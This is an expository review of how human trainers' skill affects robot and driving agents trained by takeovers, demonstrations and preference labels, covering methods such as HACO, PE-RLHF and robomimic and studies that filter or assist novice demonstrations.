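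Both groups of mentors used an older method called HACO (human-AI copilot optimization), which Li, Peng and Zhou introduced in 2022. A HACO agent receives no reward from the simulator. It learns from takeovers, which the software interprets as proof that the agent's action was wrong and the human's was right, while it treats silence as approval. The software keeps a substitute for Q, written Q̂, and during each takeover adjusts it to make this difference as low as possible:

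Q̂(s, a_agent) − Q̂(s, a_human)

This raises the value of what the human did and lowers the value of what the agent was about to do. The values then spread back to earlier situations, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The agent also receives a penalty when it causes a takeover. The software represents each action as an arrow whose coordinates are steering and throttle, and the penalty is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the agent's arrow and the human's. If the agent accelerates straight ahead and the human brakes, the arrows point in opposite directions and the penalty is 2. If the human also accelerates, but half as hard, the penalty is zero.

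HACO has nothing like Hug-DRL's filter for bad actions. If an amateur swerves into a barrier, the software records the swerve as better than the agent's planned action, and there is no reward signal to correct this. If the same person does all the takeovers, a habit such as braking late adds a consistent bias to the training data rather than random noise.

### Traffic rules as a second opinion

Huang and colleagues propose PE-RLHF (physics-enhanced reinforcement learning with human feedback), a method with a fallback. Despite the name, it uses human takeovers rather than preference labels. The physics consists of two formulas from traffic engineering.

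The intelligent driver model controls speed. It accelerates towards a desired speed and brakes if the car ahead is too close. With Huang and colleagues' settings, the desired gap behind a car moving at the same speed is 10 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.5 seconds, which is 25 metres at 36 km/h.

A formula called MOBIL handles lane changes by comparing the accelerations that cars could manage before and after the change. The car changes lanes if

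own gain + 0.1 · (gain of new follower + gain of old follower) > 0.2

Suppose a lane change raises the car's acceleration by 0.5, lowers that of the car behind it in the new lane by 1, and raises that of the car behind it in the old lane by 0.2. The other two cars lose a net 0.8, which is weighted by 0.1, so the total is 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42 and the car changes lanes.

When the mentor takes over, the software estimates the values of the mentor's action and the rule-based action. It uses the mentor's action if that action's value is higher by at least a set margin. Otherwise, it uses the rule-based action. The agent learns from whichever action the software used. Suppose the car is approaching a roadblock and the mentor swerves left. The swerve's value is higher by at least the margin, so the car swerves. If the mentor then steers too far and nearly leaves the road, the rule-based action has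 the higher value and replaces the mentor's.

When the rules drove alone, the car completed only 31% of test drives, often because it got stuck behind broken-down vehicles or cones. The rules can still help an amateur because the two tend to fail in different situations, and the software needs only one of them to choose well.

Huang and colleagues prove that the combined policy performs at least as well as the rules alone. The proof assumes that the software always picks the better action, but in practice it relies on estimates of which action is better. By default, it learns to make these estimates from 10,000 steps of high-quality human driving before the main training begins. The fallback therefore reduces the need for a skilled driver during the main training, but the software still needs one at the start.

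### What the fallback changed

The simulator adds one safety violation for every time step in which the car collides with something. The violations in the table are totals for the whole of training:

| Method | Mentor | Success in tests | Violations in training | Training steps with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | Amateur | 75% | 165.5 | 48% |
| HACO | Professional | 82% | 36.6 | 31% |
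| PE-RLHF | Amateur | 83% | 35.2 | 29% |
| PE-RLHF | Professional | 85% | 16.6 | 26% |

With HACO, agents trained by amateurs had a success rate in tests 7 percentage points lower than agents trained by professionals, and four and a half times as many violations in training. The fallback cut the gap in success to 2 points, but amateurs' agents still had about twice as many violations. On both measures, amateurs with the fallback did about as well as professionals without it.

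A safety gap may have remained because the fallback rules can replace an amateur's bad steering only during a takeover. If the amateur notices a danger too late, the agent is still driving and the rules can't prevent a collision. Collisions in a simulator harm no one, but on a real road, safety during training would matter as much as the quality of the finished agent.

The finished agents can also differ in ways that success rates don't show. Agents that professionals trained with PE-RLHF overtook 16.3 vehicles in the tests, compared with 11.7 for the amateurs' agents. It is unclear which group's agents were safer. At the end of training, the amateurs' agents averaged 0.77 violations per test drive and the professionals' agents averaged 0.47, but another set of averages in the same paper shows slightly fewer violations for the amateurs' agents, 25.5 against 27.3.

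Low statistical power is a problem. Huang and colleagues ran each combination three times and do not state how many mentors took part, so each level of expertise may have been represented by a single person. With three runs per group, an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three standard deviations. The remaining gap in training violations is about one, so it could be due to chance. Repeated runs with the same mentor also provide little evidence about other people. The fallback plausibly affects the gap, since the mechanism is clear, but these numbers do not establish how large the effect is.

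The training method mattered much more than the choice of trainer. Huang and colleagues recorded nearly an hour of human driving with a 100% success rate and used it to train agents in several ways. Behaviour cloning produced an agent that barely moved and never completed a test drive. HG-DAgger and IWR, which added human takeovers to the recording and imitated both, reached success rates of 20% and 61%. IWR gives extra weight to the moments when a human took over, which may be why it did so much better.

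### Why the software stopped using amateurs' actions

Huang and colleagues also tracked how often PE-RLHF selected the mentor's action over the rule-based one during takeovers. With professional mentors, it did so about 60–70% of the time throughout training. With amateurs, the share began at a similar level but fell almost to zero by around step 25,000 of 30,000.

They suggest that the amateurs became tired or inconsistent. Another possibility is that the agent had learned to handle easy situations, so the remaining takeovers happened in situations too difficult for an amateur. The distinction matters because a break would help a tired mentor but not an unskilled one. The study does not show which explanation is right, and if only one amateur took part, the decline may just reflect that person's poor performance that day.

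The software overruled even professionals in 30–40% of cases. Similarly, the experienced operators in *Q-OIL* were better at choosing when to intervene than at making corrections. A mentor whose actions the software rejects can still help by choosing when to take over. In one test run where the human took over less often, success fell from 85% to 58%.

When Huang and colleagues raised the margin in the selection rule, the software relied more on the rules and the gap between amateurs and professionals narrowed. Lowering it gave the professionals' skill more effect, especially on overtaking. A high margin protects the agent from a novice's mistakes but discards some of an expert's good actions. A method that estimated each trainer's reliability could set a different margin for each person.

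### Does the action matter more than the timing?

Few newer studies vary the skill of the person who takes over. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) includes a small comparison with a robot arm pushing a T-shaped block. The skilled operator knew when to intervene and needed an average of 99 steps to complete the task, while the other was prone to mistakes and needed 125. SiLRI, a new method based on reinforcement learning, stayed at a success rate of around 74% late in training and depended less on the operator's skill than HG-DAgger, which imitates the operator. This fits the pattern in driving, where imitation leaves an agent more exposed to its trainer's errors, but the comparison had only one operator at each skill level.

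Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, compared experienced and inexperienced drivers in the CARLA simulator and found that experience mattered little. Their system learns how humans drive and when they need to take over, then blends the learned human policy with the original one. For example, if the original policy steers at −0.16, the human policy steers at −0.34, and the system estimates an 80% chance that a takeover is needed, the car steers at −0.30. The method raised the driving scores of three existing systems by 32% to 47%.

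Experienced drivers may be better at spotting danger early and handling a steering wheel, but the set-up may have given them little chance to show either skill. During data collection, the software triggered a takeover when a score based on nearby traffic, distance from the planned path and the state of the car passed a threshold. The drivers then steered with a keyboard.

*RoG-DAgger* (2026) offers evidence that the timing of takeovers can matter more than the quality of the trainer's driving. The trainers were computer programs, so the researchers could change the trainer while keeping the same rules for when it took over. Switching to a program designed to give better guidance did not improve the agent's driving score, which was 86.8 with the new trainer and 87.6 with the old one.

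The paper's explanation is that the takeovers came too early. They kept the agent out of the dangerous situations its mistakes would have caused, where better guidance would have been most useful. One common trigger for a takeover is disagreement between trainer and agent, which can occur even when both have chosen a safe action. Another relies on an estimated time to collision that assumes the car will neither brake nor steer. A nervous human supervisor could also take over too early, and driving well afterward would not correct that.

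## How much does a robot lose by learning from novice demonstrations?

A demonstration covers the whole task, unlike a takeover, so it also includes everything the operator does badly. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robot arms to put a square nut on a rod. An arm that copied two experienced operators succeeded in 58.7% of attempts, compared with 22.0% for one that copied two inexperienced operators. A different learning method narrowed the gap on this task and almost closed it on an easier one.

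### How an operator's habits get into the policy

Behaviour cloning adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. For each recorded situation s and action a, training lowers

−log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the action was useful. Suppose a novice hovers above the nut for three seconds while lining up the gripper. If the software records 20 situations a second, it gets 60 examples in which the right response to the view of a nut is to do nothing. A policy that sees only the present moment may then stop above the nut and stay there, since nothing in its view changes.

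Operators who handle the same situation in different ways cause another problem. If half of them go round an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a simple policy that predicts a single action will roughly average the two and steer straight into the obstacle. This can happen even if every operator is excellent. More flexible policies can learn both options, but they need enough examples of each.

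Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how far such errors can take a robot from the situations in its recordings:

drift ≤ (1/H) · Σ (H − t) · mismatch(t)

Here H is the number of steps in the task, and mismatch(t) measures how much the policy's choices at step t differ from the demonstrator's. Early errors get more weight because they leave more time for the robot to drift. If the mismatch is the same at every step, the limit grows in proportion to the length of the task. Experienced operators typically took about 190 steps to demonstrate the nut task and inexperienced ones about 350, so for the same mismatch the limit is about 1.8 times as high for the inexperienced group. The formula gives only an upper limit, and the actual drift may be much smaller.

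Some random errors in demonstrations average out, but a consistent bias, such as a habit of grasping the nut in the wrong place, does not. When Belkhale and colleagues added random noise to the actions of a scripted controller, a policy trained on plenty of recordings still performed fairly well. A little noise even helped, because the controller encountered a wider range of situations. With few recordings, the same noise made the policy perform much worse.

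### Six operators and a square nut

Robomimic, a collection of recordings and software from Mandlekar and colleagues, became a standard test for methods that learn from imperfect demonstrations. Six people remotely controlled simulated robot arms, and each person demonstrated every task 50 times. The researchers labelled two of them "better" (experienced), two "okay" (adequate) and two "worse" (inexperienced). In the Square task, the arm had to fit a nut over a rod, which takes precision. In the easier Can task, it had to move a drinks can from one bin to another.

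The researchers trained one policy by plain behaviour cloning, which uses only the present observation. Another used a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier observations and so gives the policy a memory. The table shows how often each policy succeeded:

| Demonstrations from | Number | Square, plain | Square, memory | Can, plain | Can, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
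| Better | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 99.3% |
| Okay | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% | 72.0% | 95.3% |
| Worse | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% | 56.7% | 92.0% |
| Better and okay | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% | 90.7% | 100% |
| Better and worse | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% | 76.0% | 100% |
| Okay and worse | 200 | 28.7% | 55.3% | 74.7% | 98.7% |

Memory reduced the gap between the better and worse operators from 37 percentage points to 27 on Square, and from 27 to 7 on Can. Memory probably helps because people react to what has just happened as well as to what they see. After a missed grasp, an operator may back away and try again from a position that looks just like the one before the attempt. A policy without memory cannot tell these two moments apart.

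The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. Each group had only two people, so one person's habits could have a large effect. The researchers also tested each policy many times during training and reported its best score, which is rarely practical with a real robot. When they chose a policy by the usual offline methods, its success rate was 10% to 100% lower in relative terms. Belkhale and colleagues report much lower success rates (36%, 12% and 2%) for plain cloning on the same three sets of Square demonstrations.

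### The same novice data can help or harm

Adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better operators' lowered plain cloning's success rate on Square from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised the success rate of the policy with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%.

The rise of 7.3 points could be due to chance, because there were only three training runs per dataset and their results varied by several points. But the policy with memory also improved the other three times the researchers added the worse operators' data. Plain cloning's success rate fell only when the original data was good, and it hardly changed when the worse recordings were added to the okay ones.

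A likely explanation is that a policy with memory can use the last few seconds to identify which way of doing the task it is following, and continue in the same way. It can then learn from a novice's recoveries without blending them into the expert's smooth approach. Memory may not be the only reason, because the more successful policy could also represent several alternative actions for one situation. When Mandlekar and colleagues removed this ability, the policy did much worse on the data from all six operators.

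The mixture also had twice as many demonstrations as the better operators' data alone, so part of the benefit may come from quantity. The ideal comparison would be 200 demonstrations from the same two experienced operators, but the closest available is 200 from one experienced operator, with which the policy with memory reached 84.0%. Doubling the data therefore added about 18 points with expert recordings and about 7 with novice recordings. By this rough estimate, a novice's demonstration improved the policy about 40% as much as an expert's, and it took nearly twice as long to record.

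BCQ, an offline reinforcement learning method, did badly with human recordings, and adding the worse operators' data cut its success rate on Square from 32.0% to 15.3%. It had done well on recordings of good and bad computer-controlled robots. Offline reinforcement learning seems suited to such mixed data because it estimates which recorded actions lead to success and favours those.

### Measuring consistency

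Training a policy to find out whether demonstrations are good takes a lot of resources. In *Consistency Matters*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of poor demonstrations in the recordings themselves. They calculated up to ten properties of each demonstration, and path length and jerk were among the most informative. Path length is the total distance the robot's hand travels, so detours increase it. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so it is high when movements are abrupt or shaky.

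An operator is consistent if these values change little from one trial to the next. Sakr and colleagues measured this by the range, which is the highest value minus the lowest. Another common measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Three imaginary operators illustrate the difference:

| Path lengths in three trials | Range | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
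| 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.1 |
| 3.6, 4.0 and 4.4 m | 0.8 m | 0.1 |
| 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8 m | 1.6 m | 0.4 |

The second operator's route is twice as long as the first's but equally consistent relative to its length. The third operator is often quicker than the second, but the third's demonstrations would be harder for a policy to copy.

In Sakr and colleagues' experiments, people taught a robot by moving its arm by hand. Twenty-four people taught one robot to press buttons, and thirty taught another to move a bottle without spilling. An algorithm sorted the sets of demonstrations into a consistent and an inconsistent group. Robots that learned from consistent sets pressed 76% of the buttons, compared with 24% for inconsistent sets. In the bottle task, where the score also accounted for the risk of spilling, the figures were 79% and 25%.

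The inconsistent demonstrations also tended to have longer paths and more jerk, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of inconsistency and general clumsiness. They suggest that some of a novice's disadvantage disappears quickly. In the button task, the robots' success rate rose from 52% after people's first round of demonstrations to 85% after their sixth. Most of the improvement came in a second session, one to three days after the first.

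A measure of consistency that compares single moments can also miss differences in strategy. Belkhale and colleagues measured how much operators' actions varied between similar situations in the Square task. The worse operators scored 0.061 and the better ones 0.062, although the worse operators' data produced a far less successful policy. In the recordings, the worse operators sometimes grasped other parts of the nut instead of its handle.

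### Eighteen novices, four experts and a mug

Few recent studies directly compare policies trained by novices with policies trained by experts. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi et al., October 2026) is an exception. In the study, 18 novices and four experts operated a simulated five-fingered robot hand to put a mug in a box. A sensor tracked the operator's own hand, and the robot hand followed its movements. The novices reported no skill in operating robots. The experts had done research on robot imitation learning or operated robots in competitions, and one was the paper's first author.

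Each participant practised for at least ten minutes and until they had succeeded 20 times, then made 100 attempts. With a normal view of the robot hand, six novices succeeded in an average of 53.3% of attempts and the experts in 90.0%. The novices' success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

The other 12 novices saw the robot hand as a set of dots on its fingertips and joints, so that the hand did not hide the mug. Six of them saw all the dots in bright colours, while the other six saw bright colours only on the thumb and index finger.

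The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group, which removed the experts' advantage in quantity. One type of policy observed the scene as a cloud of 3D points, along with the position of the robot's joints. The other observed only the positions of the dots and two points on the mug. The table shows how often they succeeded within 400 steps, with some figures calculated from differences that the paper reports:

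| Who gave the demonstrations | Successful attempts by people | Policy with point cloud | Policy with dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, normal view | 53% | 48% | 56% |
| Novices, all dots coloured | 59% | 54% | 54% |
| Novices, thumb and index finger coloured | 74% | 46% | 57% |
| Experts, normal view | 90% | 62% | 70% |

With the normal view, policies trained by novices were about 14 points behind those trained by experts, whichever type of observation the policies used. When the policies had 600 steps to finish, the gap was about 12 points. Every demonstration in the comparison was successful, so the difference must lie in how people did the task. In successful trials, the experts moved the robot's wrist 1.55 metres on average, compared with 2.01 metres for the novices, and the experts' jerk varied less between trials (coefficient of variation 0.24 against 0.35).

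The ranking of the novice groups depended on what the policy observed. Demonstrations from novices who saw a coloured thumb and index finger were the worst novice data for the policy that observed the point cloud and the best for the policy that observed dots. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that operators rely on the cues they see, and that their actions can seem inconsistent when the policy doesn't receive those cues.

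But this explanation doesn't fit the group who saw all the dots in colour, since policies trained on their data did no better when they observed the dots too. The reversal also nearly disappears when policies have more time, with the thumb-and-finger data's lead over the other novice data falling from 14 points when policies had 200 steps to 1 point when they had 400. With six people in each group, a few unusually good or bad operators could have changed the order.

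A test on a physical robot was too small to settle the question. After further training on five real demonstrations, the policies that used the point cloud succeeded in 5, 6, 7 and 6 out of 10 trials, in the order of the table. A result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, so a gap of 14 points could easily go unnoticed.

### Filtering out bad demonstrations

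If novices record both good and bad demonstrations, a laboratory can try to discard the bad ones. The simplest filter keeps only demonstrations that completed the task, but *Learning from the Best*, a 2026 paper on measuring smoothness, points out that this ignores differences in quality among the successful ones. The gap in the mug experiment supports this objection.

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, ranked demonstrations by the movement of the robot's hand and discarded the worst half. They used the robomimic tasks with two sets of human data, one from robomimic's six operators and the other from 15 non-experts:

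| Data | Task | All demonstrations | Best half |
|---|---|---|---|
| robomimic operators | Can | 91% | 100% |
| robomimic operators | Square | 87% | 90% |
| Non-experts | Can | 31% | 86% |
| Non-experts | Square | 44% | 79% |

Filtering greatly improved policies trained on the non-experts' data but made little difference to those trained on robomimic's, which had less room to improve. These policies received the exact positions of objects. With camera images instead, filtering helped policies trained on the non-experts' data less, raising success on Can from 5% to 21% and on Square from 21% to 34%.

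The automatic ranking also gave higher success rates than quality labels on both tasks. Choosing half of the non-experts' demonstrations by labelled quality gave 71% on Can and 73% on Square.

It is less clear what the ranking measures. Sojib and colleagues describe it as a measure of shakiness. They split each movement into slow and fast oscillations and add up their power. By Parseval's theorem, this total depends on which positions the hand visited and for how long, but not on their order. A smooth movement and a jittery one would therefore get the same score if they spent the same time at each position. If the software follows the published formula, the ranking may work mainly because it penalises long demonstrations, which tend to come from less skilled operators.

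Even a true measure of smoothness can fail. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, took perfect demonstrations from a simple simulator and damaged 40% of them. In one experiment, the damage was mostly of the kind that unsteady hands might cause. In the other, the robot let go of the object on the way to its goal. Bedi then used seven filters to choose the training data:

| Training data | Unsteady demonstrations | Dropped objects |
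|---|---|---|
| Everything, including damaged demonstrations | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| Chosen by smoothness | 70.0% | 27.3% |
| Undamaged demonstrations only | 72.0% | 62.7% |

Filtering for smoothness worked well against unsteadiness but favoured demonstrations that dropped the object. The fall from 36.0% to 27.3% could be chance, since Bedi trained only three policies for each filter, but there was no sign of a benefit. The best filter against dropped objects compared each demonstration's path with the most similar paths in the collection, and it reached only 48.0%.

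Bedi's example is rather artificial, because checking whether the object reached the goal should catch every drop. Real novices also make mistakes that Bedi did not simulate. Using a success check and a motion filter together would be a sensible precaution, because each can catch errors that the other misses.

How well a filter spots bad recordings also doesn't reliably predict how good the resulting policy will be. Two of Bedi's filters were fairly good at identifying dropped objects, but the policies trained on their selections differed by 11 points. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) address this problem by scoring each demonstration on how much it helps the policy predict a separate set of validation demonstrations. They report better policies in simulation and on real robots. The method still needs validation demonstrations worth imitating, which a skilled person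 may have to provide.

Filtering takes place after demonstrations are recorded. Some learning algorithms instead estimate each demonstrator's expertise during training, and some researchers coach operators before recording begins.

### Helping operators while they demonstrate

Software can also improve a demonstration as it happens. With shared control, the operator decides what to do and an automatic assistant adjusts the fine movements. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, built an assistant that adds a small correction to each command:

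final action = operator's command + α · correction

The constant α sets how large the correction can be. To train the assistant, the researchers recorded less than five minutes of human operation and used the recording to build a simulated operator. The assistant then used reinforcement learning to learn which corrections helped the simulated operator succeed.

Twelve novices, each with fewer than 20 earlier attempts at remote control, used a real robot arm to fit a gear onto a shaft, with and without the assistant. Sha and colleagues trained policies on recordings from five of them and tested each policy 20 times without any assistance:

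| Training data | Gear picked up | Gear fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Equal attempts, unassisted | 7/20 | 1/20 |
| Equal attempts, assisted | 18/20 | 11/20 |
| Equal successes, unassisted | 6/20 | 0/20 |
| Equal successes, assisted | 19/20 | 9/20 |

The lower half of the table is better evidence about demonstration quality, because both policies learned from the same number of successful demonstrations. A difference as large as 9 against 0 would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.001). But this compares only two trained policies, and other novices' data might give a different result. Sha and colleagues think assisted demonstrations were easier to learn from because operators made fewer sudden recoveries and approached the gear more consistently.

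Simulations suggest that shared control may narrow the gap between novices and experts by helping novices more. On a peg-insertion task, the assistant raised average progress from 85% to 99% with a simulated operator modelled on real people, but lowered it from 99% to 93% with a near-perfect one. On a harder task, tightening a nut, it helped both. The user study can't confirm that novices benefit more, because its four experienced operators did a different task. The approach also requires a simulation in which the assistant can practise, so it is harder to use for a task like folding shirts.

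Another option is to keep correcting the robot after the first demonstrations. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience did this over three rounds as a robot learned to hang up mugs. The overall share of interventions fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another, and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. This suggests that the robot improved with all three, although the operators may also have become more tolerant of its mistakes.

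### Do large pretrained policies make skill matter less?

Robots increasingly start from a large policy already trained on thousands of recordings. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A laboratory then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on a few demonstrations of a new task. If the model can already produce smooth movements, the quality of any one person's demonstrations might matter less.

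Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, tested whether vision-language-action (VLA) models benefit from information about the quality of demonstrations. They gave three models extra training on 5,000 simulated demonstrations from crowdworkers, which included hesitations and detours, and then fine-tuned them on 24 other tasks. In one version, software scored each demonstration from 1 to 5 by how steadily it made progress and added the score to the written instruction. This let the model learn from every recording, and the researchers asked for quality 5 when they tested it.

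| Model | No crowdworker data | Crowdworker data | Crowdworker data with quality scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.8% | 57.4% | 58.0% |
| X-VLA | 6.2% | 25.8% | 27.8% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 5.1% | 8.8% |

π0.5 benefited enormously from the imperfect demonstrations but gained almost nothing from knowing which ones were good. The paper reports a 74% relative improvement for SmolVLA, but that is less than 4 percentage points. Strong models may therefore need less help sorting good data from bad at this stage, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

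A few poor demonstrations can make up most of the data used for fine-tuning. Sojib and colleagues asked five residents of a retirement community, most of them in their eighties, to teach a robot to open a microwave. Each gave between 15 and 20 demonstrations after up to half an hour of familiarisation. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of π0.5, a pretrained robot policy, for each person. The copies succeeded in an average of 15% of trials when trained on all the demonstrations and 38% when trained on only the best 60% of them. Success rates rose for all five people, by between 5 and 40 percentage points. Poor demonstrations therefore harmed the policy despite its pretraining. But the study had no expert demonstrators, so it doesn't show how much better an expert's data would have been.

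If a policy has already learned a particular style of movement, matching that style may also matter more than the demonstrator's success or skill. *DATAFARM* (2026) compares two sets of automatically generated demonstrations for fine-tuning π0.5. An ordinary planning program completed its tasks, but training on its movements raised the model's average progress only from 27.0% to 43.3%. Training on demonstrations designed to resemble human remote control raised it to 84.7%. An expert with an unusual technique might therefore be less useful to a pretrained model than an ordinary operator who moves like the people in its original training data.

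## Is the best performer also the best teacher?

A skilled operator's demonstrations usually train a better robot, but someone can perform a task perfectly without knowing how to teach it. A teacher also has to know which situations the learner will get into, which examples will help it most and what it will be able to do after the lesson.

### An adviser who has never made a beginner's mistakes

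Cruz and colleagues studied this question using software agents as the teachers. A simulated robot had to wipe both halves of a table with a sponge, moving a cup out of the way as it went. It could finish by a short route or a long one. Finishing earned a reward of 1, a mistake that made finishing impossible earned -1 and ended the attempt, and every other step earned -0.01.

The researchers let 100 agents learn the job alone for 3,000 attempts each, then compared three of them as possible advisers:

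| Agent | Average reward per attempt | Average visits to each situation | Standard deviation of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the short route | 0.111 | 1,121 | 1,571 |
| Specialist in the long route | −0.178 | 1,561 | 1,629 |
| All-rounder | −0.004 | 1,308 | 948 |

The short-route specialist performed best, but it had never visited some of the task's 53 situations and had not learned the best action in them. The all-rounder had practised both routes about equally. Cruz and colleagues propose choosing the adviser whose visit counts have the smallest standard deviation, which here is the all-rounder.

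They then used the short-route specialist and the all-rounder to advise 100 new learners each, with a 25% chance of advice. The specialist's learners collected reward slightly faster than learners without an adviser, but the two groups were at a similar level after 400 attempts. The all-rounder's learners improved faster and reached a higher reward. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the results come from one adviser of each type and the paper presents them as curves, without a statistical test.

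Gaps in an adviser's knowledge matter because bad advice does a lot of harm. When Cruz and colleagues varied the accuracy of the advice, learners whose adviser was right 80% of the time did about as well as learners without one. At 95%, they did almost as well as with perfect advice. Giving advice more often did not make up for low accuracy. A single wrong action could end an attempt, and the chance that five suggestions are all right is only 33% at 80% accuracy, compared with 77% at 95% accuracy.

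Cruz and colleagues compare their specialist to a good footballer who makes a poor coach, but they knew of no study that confirmed the pattern in people. The experiment may exaggerate the disadvantage of human specialists, because people can often reason about situations they have never been in.

### The most efficient path can be a poor lesson

People seem to realise that teaching a task differs from performing it. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked people to cross a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours were safe and others cost points. Some people only wanted a good score, while others knew that a learner would watch them. Those who were teaching chose paths that gave more information about which colours were safe.

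Suppose a robot is learning by watching a person play a game, and a harmless blue tile lies just off the shortest route. Someone playing for points will walk past the tile whether blue is safe or dangerous, so the robot learns nothing about blue. A teacher can deliberately step on the tile to show that blue is safe. This takes an extra move, and a robot that mistakes the detour for part of the task may copy it.

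Choosing examples well can also greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a robot has to learn how tall a seedling must be before a nursery can sell it. The answer is 30 centimetres, but the robot starts with a range of 0 to 100. It sets its cut-off between the tallest rejected plant and the shortest accepted plant it has seen. A teacher who knows this can show it one plant of 29.9 centimetres and one of 30.1, which narrows the range to 0.2 centimetres. With plants of random heights, the robot would need about 1,000 examples on average to do as well. A teacher who picks plants at random may judge them just as accurately, but doesn't choose them to suit what the robot needs to learn. Theorists call the smallest number of examples that can teach a task its teaching dimension.

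### Judging an agent by what it can do

Someone who gives preference labels has to guess how well the agent will perform after training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* with two recordings of a car, one on a short road along a cliff edge and the other on a longer road far from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. But if the agent will still be unsteady after training, labels that favour the cliff road could lead it to drive over the edge.

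The same problem arises with a simple bet, where a risky choice wins or loses 1 and a safe choice yields 0. For an expert who would win 90% of the time, the risky choice is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. For an agent that will win only 40% of the time, it is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. An expert who labels the risky choice as better because of their own chances is therefore giving the agent the wrong label, since the agent would do better with the safe choice.

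Dandekar and colleagues therefore argue that trainers should judge behaviour relative to the best policy the agent can achieve with the available training. For a simplified case, they prove that if a trainer misjudges the value of one action by δ, the agent's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, the loss can be up to ten times the error.

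To test the idea, they simulated trainers who labelled journeys across a grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliffs that cost 200. The agents took random actions some of the time, and the trainers made different assumptions about how often. The table shows the agents' average return:

| Trainer assumes | Agent never acts randomly | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
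| No random actions | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. In this grid, expecting too much of an agent did less harm than expecting too little. When half of an agent's actions were random, a trainer who expected perfection lowered its return by only about 1.1 points. A trainer who assumed that a perfect agent acted randomly half the time lowered its return by about 4.5 points.

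Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about an agent affect real people's labels. They analysed responses from 138 people in three equal groups. One group watched a video of a self-driving car performing well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of the car driving legally, faster in one and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. They did not train agents on these labels or compare skilled drivers with beginners, so we don't know whether experts are more likely to expect too much of an agent.

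### Letting trainers see what the agent has learned

If trainers misjudge the agent, showing them what it has learned should help. Researchers have tried this, and have also tried instructing trainers in how to teach. They compared novices with and without help but did not measure expert teachers, so their results show how much novices improved but not how much of the gap between novices and experts was closed.

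Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, asked 30 people with no background in robotics to teach a small robot arm to get through a maze. People guided the arm by hand, and the robot then had to manage the route from 140 starting points. The researchers scored each person's teaching by

efficiency = share of starting points mastered / number of demonstrations

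People's median efficiency was 7.6% when they could not see what the robot had learned. It was 13.4% when a screen showed the robot's predicted path from every starting point, in green if it would succeed and red if it would fail. The paper calls this an improvement of about 180%, but 13.4 is about 1.8 times 7.6, an increase of 76%. Rules about where to demonstrate next raised the median slightly further, to 14%.

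For a second experiment, Sena and Howard recruited 36 workers at a plant nursery. The workers were experts in sorting plants but had no background in robotics. They taught a larger robot to remove plants from any of 100 positions in a tray, in three sessions each. The researchers divided them into four groups of nine:

| What workers saw while teaching | Average efficiency | Demonstrations that taught little or nothing new | Positions left unlearned |
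|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts by the robot | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| The robot repeating the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| The robot trying positions the worker chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| The robot trying the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

The workers were good at sorting plants, but they didn't know which demonstrations the robot needed or how to test it. They taught much more efficiently when the researchers chose informative tests for them. The study had no comparison group of people who were new to plants, so we can't tell whether the workers' experience helped.

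Workers who saw the best tests taught the robot more with each demonstration, but the robot could do less at the end of their sessions. If the totals in the last column of the table cover all 27 sessions in each group, these workers left about 31% of positions unlearned, compared with 18% for workers who saw no tests. The robot needed about two minutes to perform the five tests after each demonstration, and sessions lasted at most 15 minutes, so these workers may have run out of time. They may also have stopped too early.

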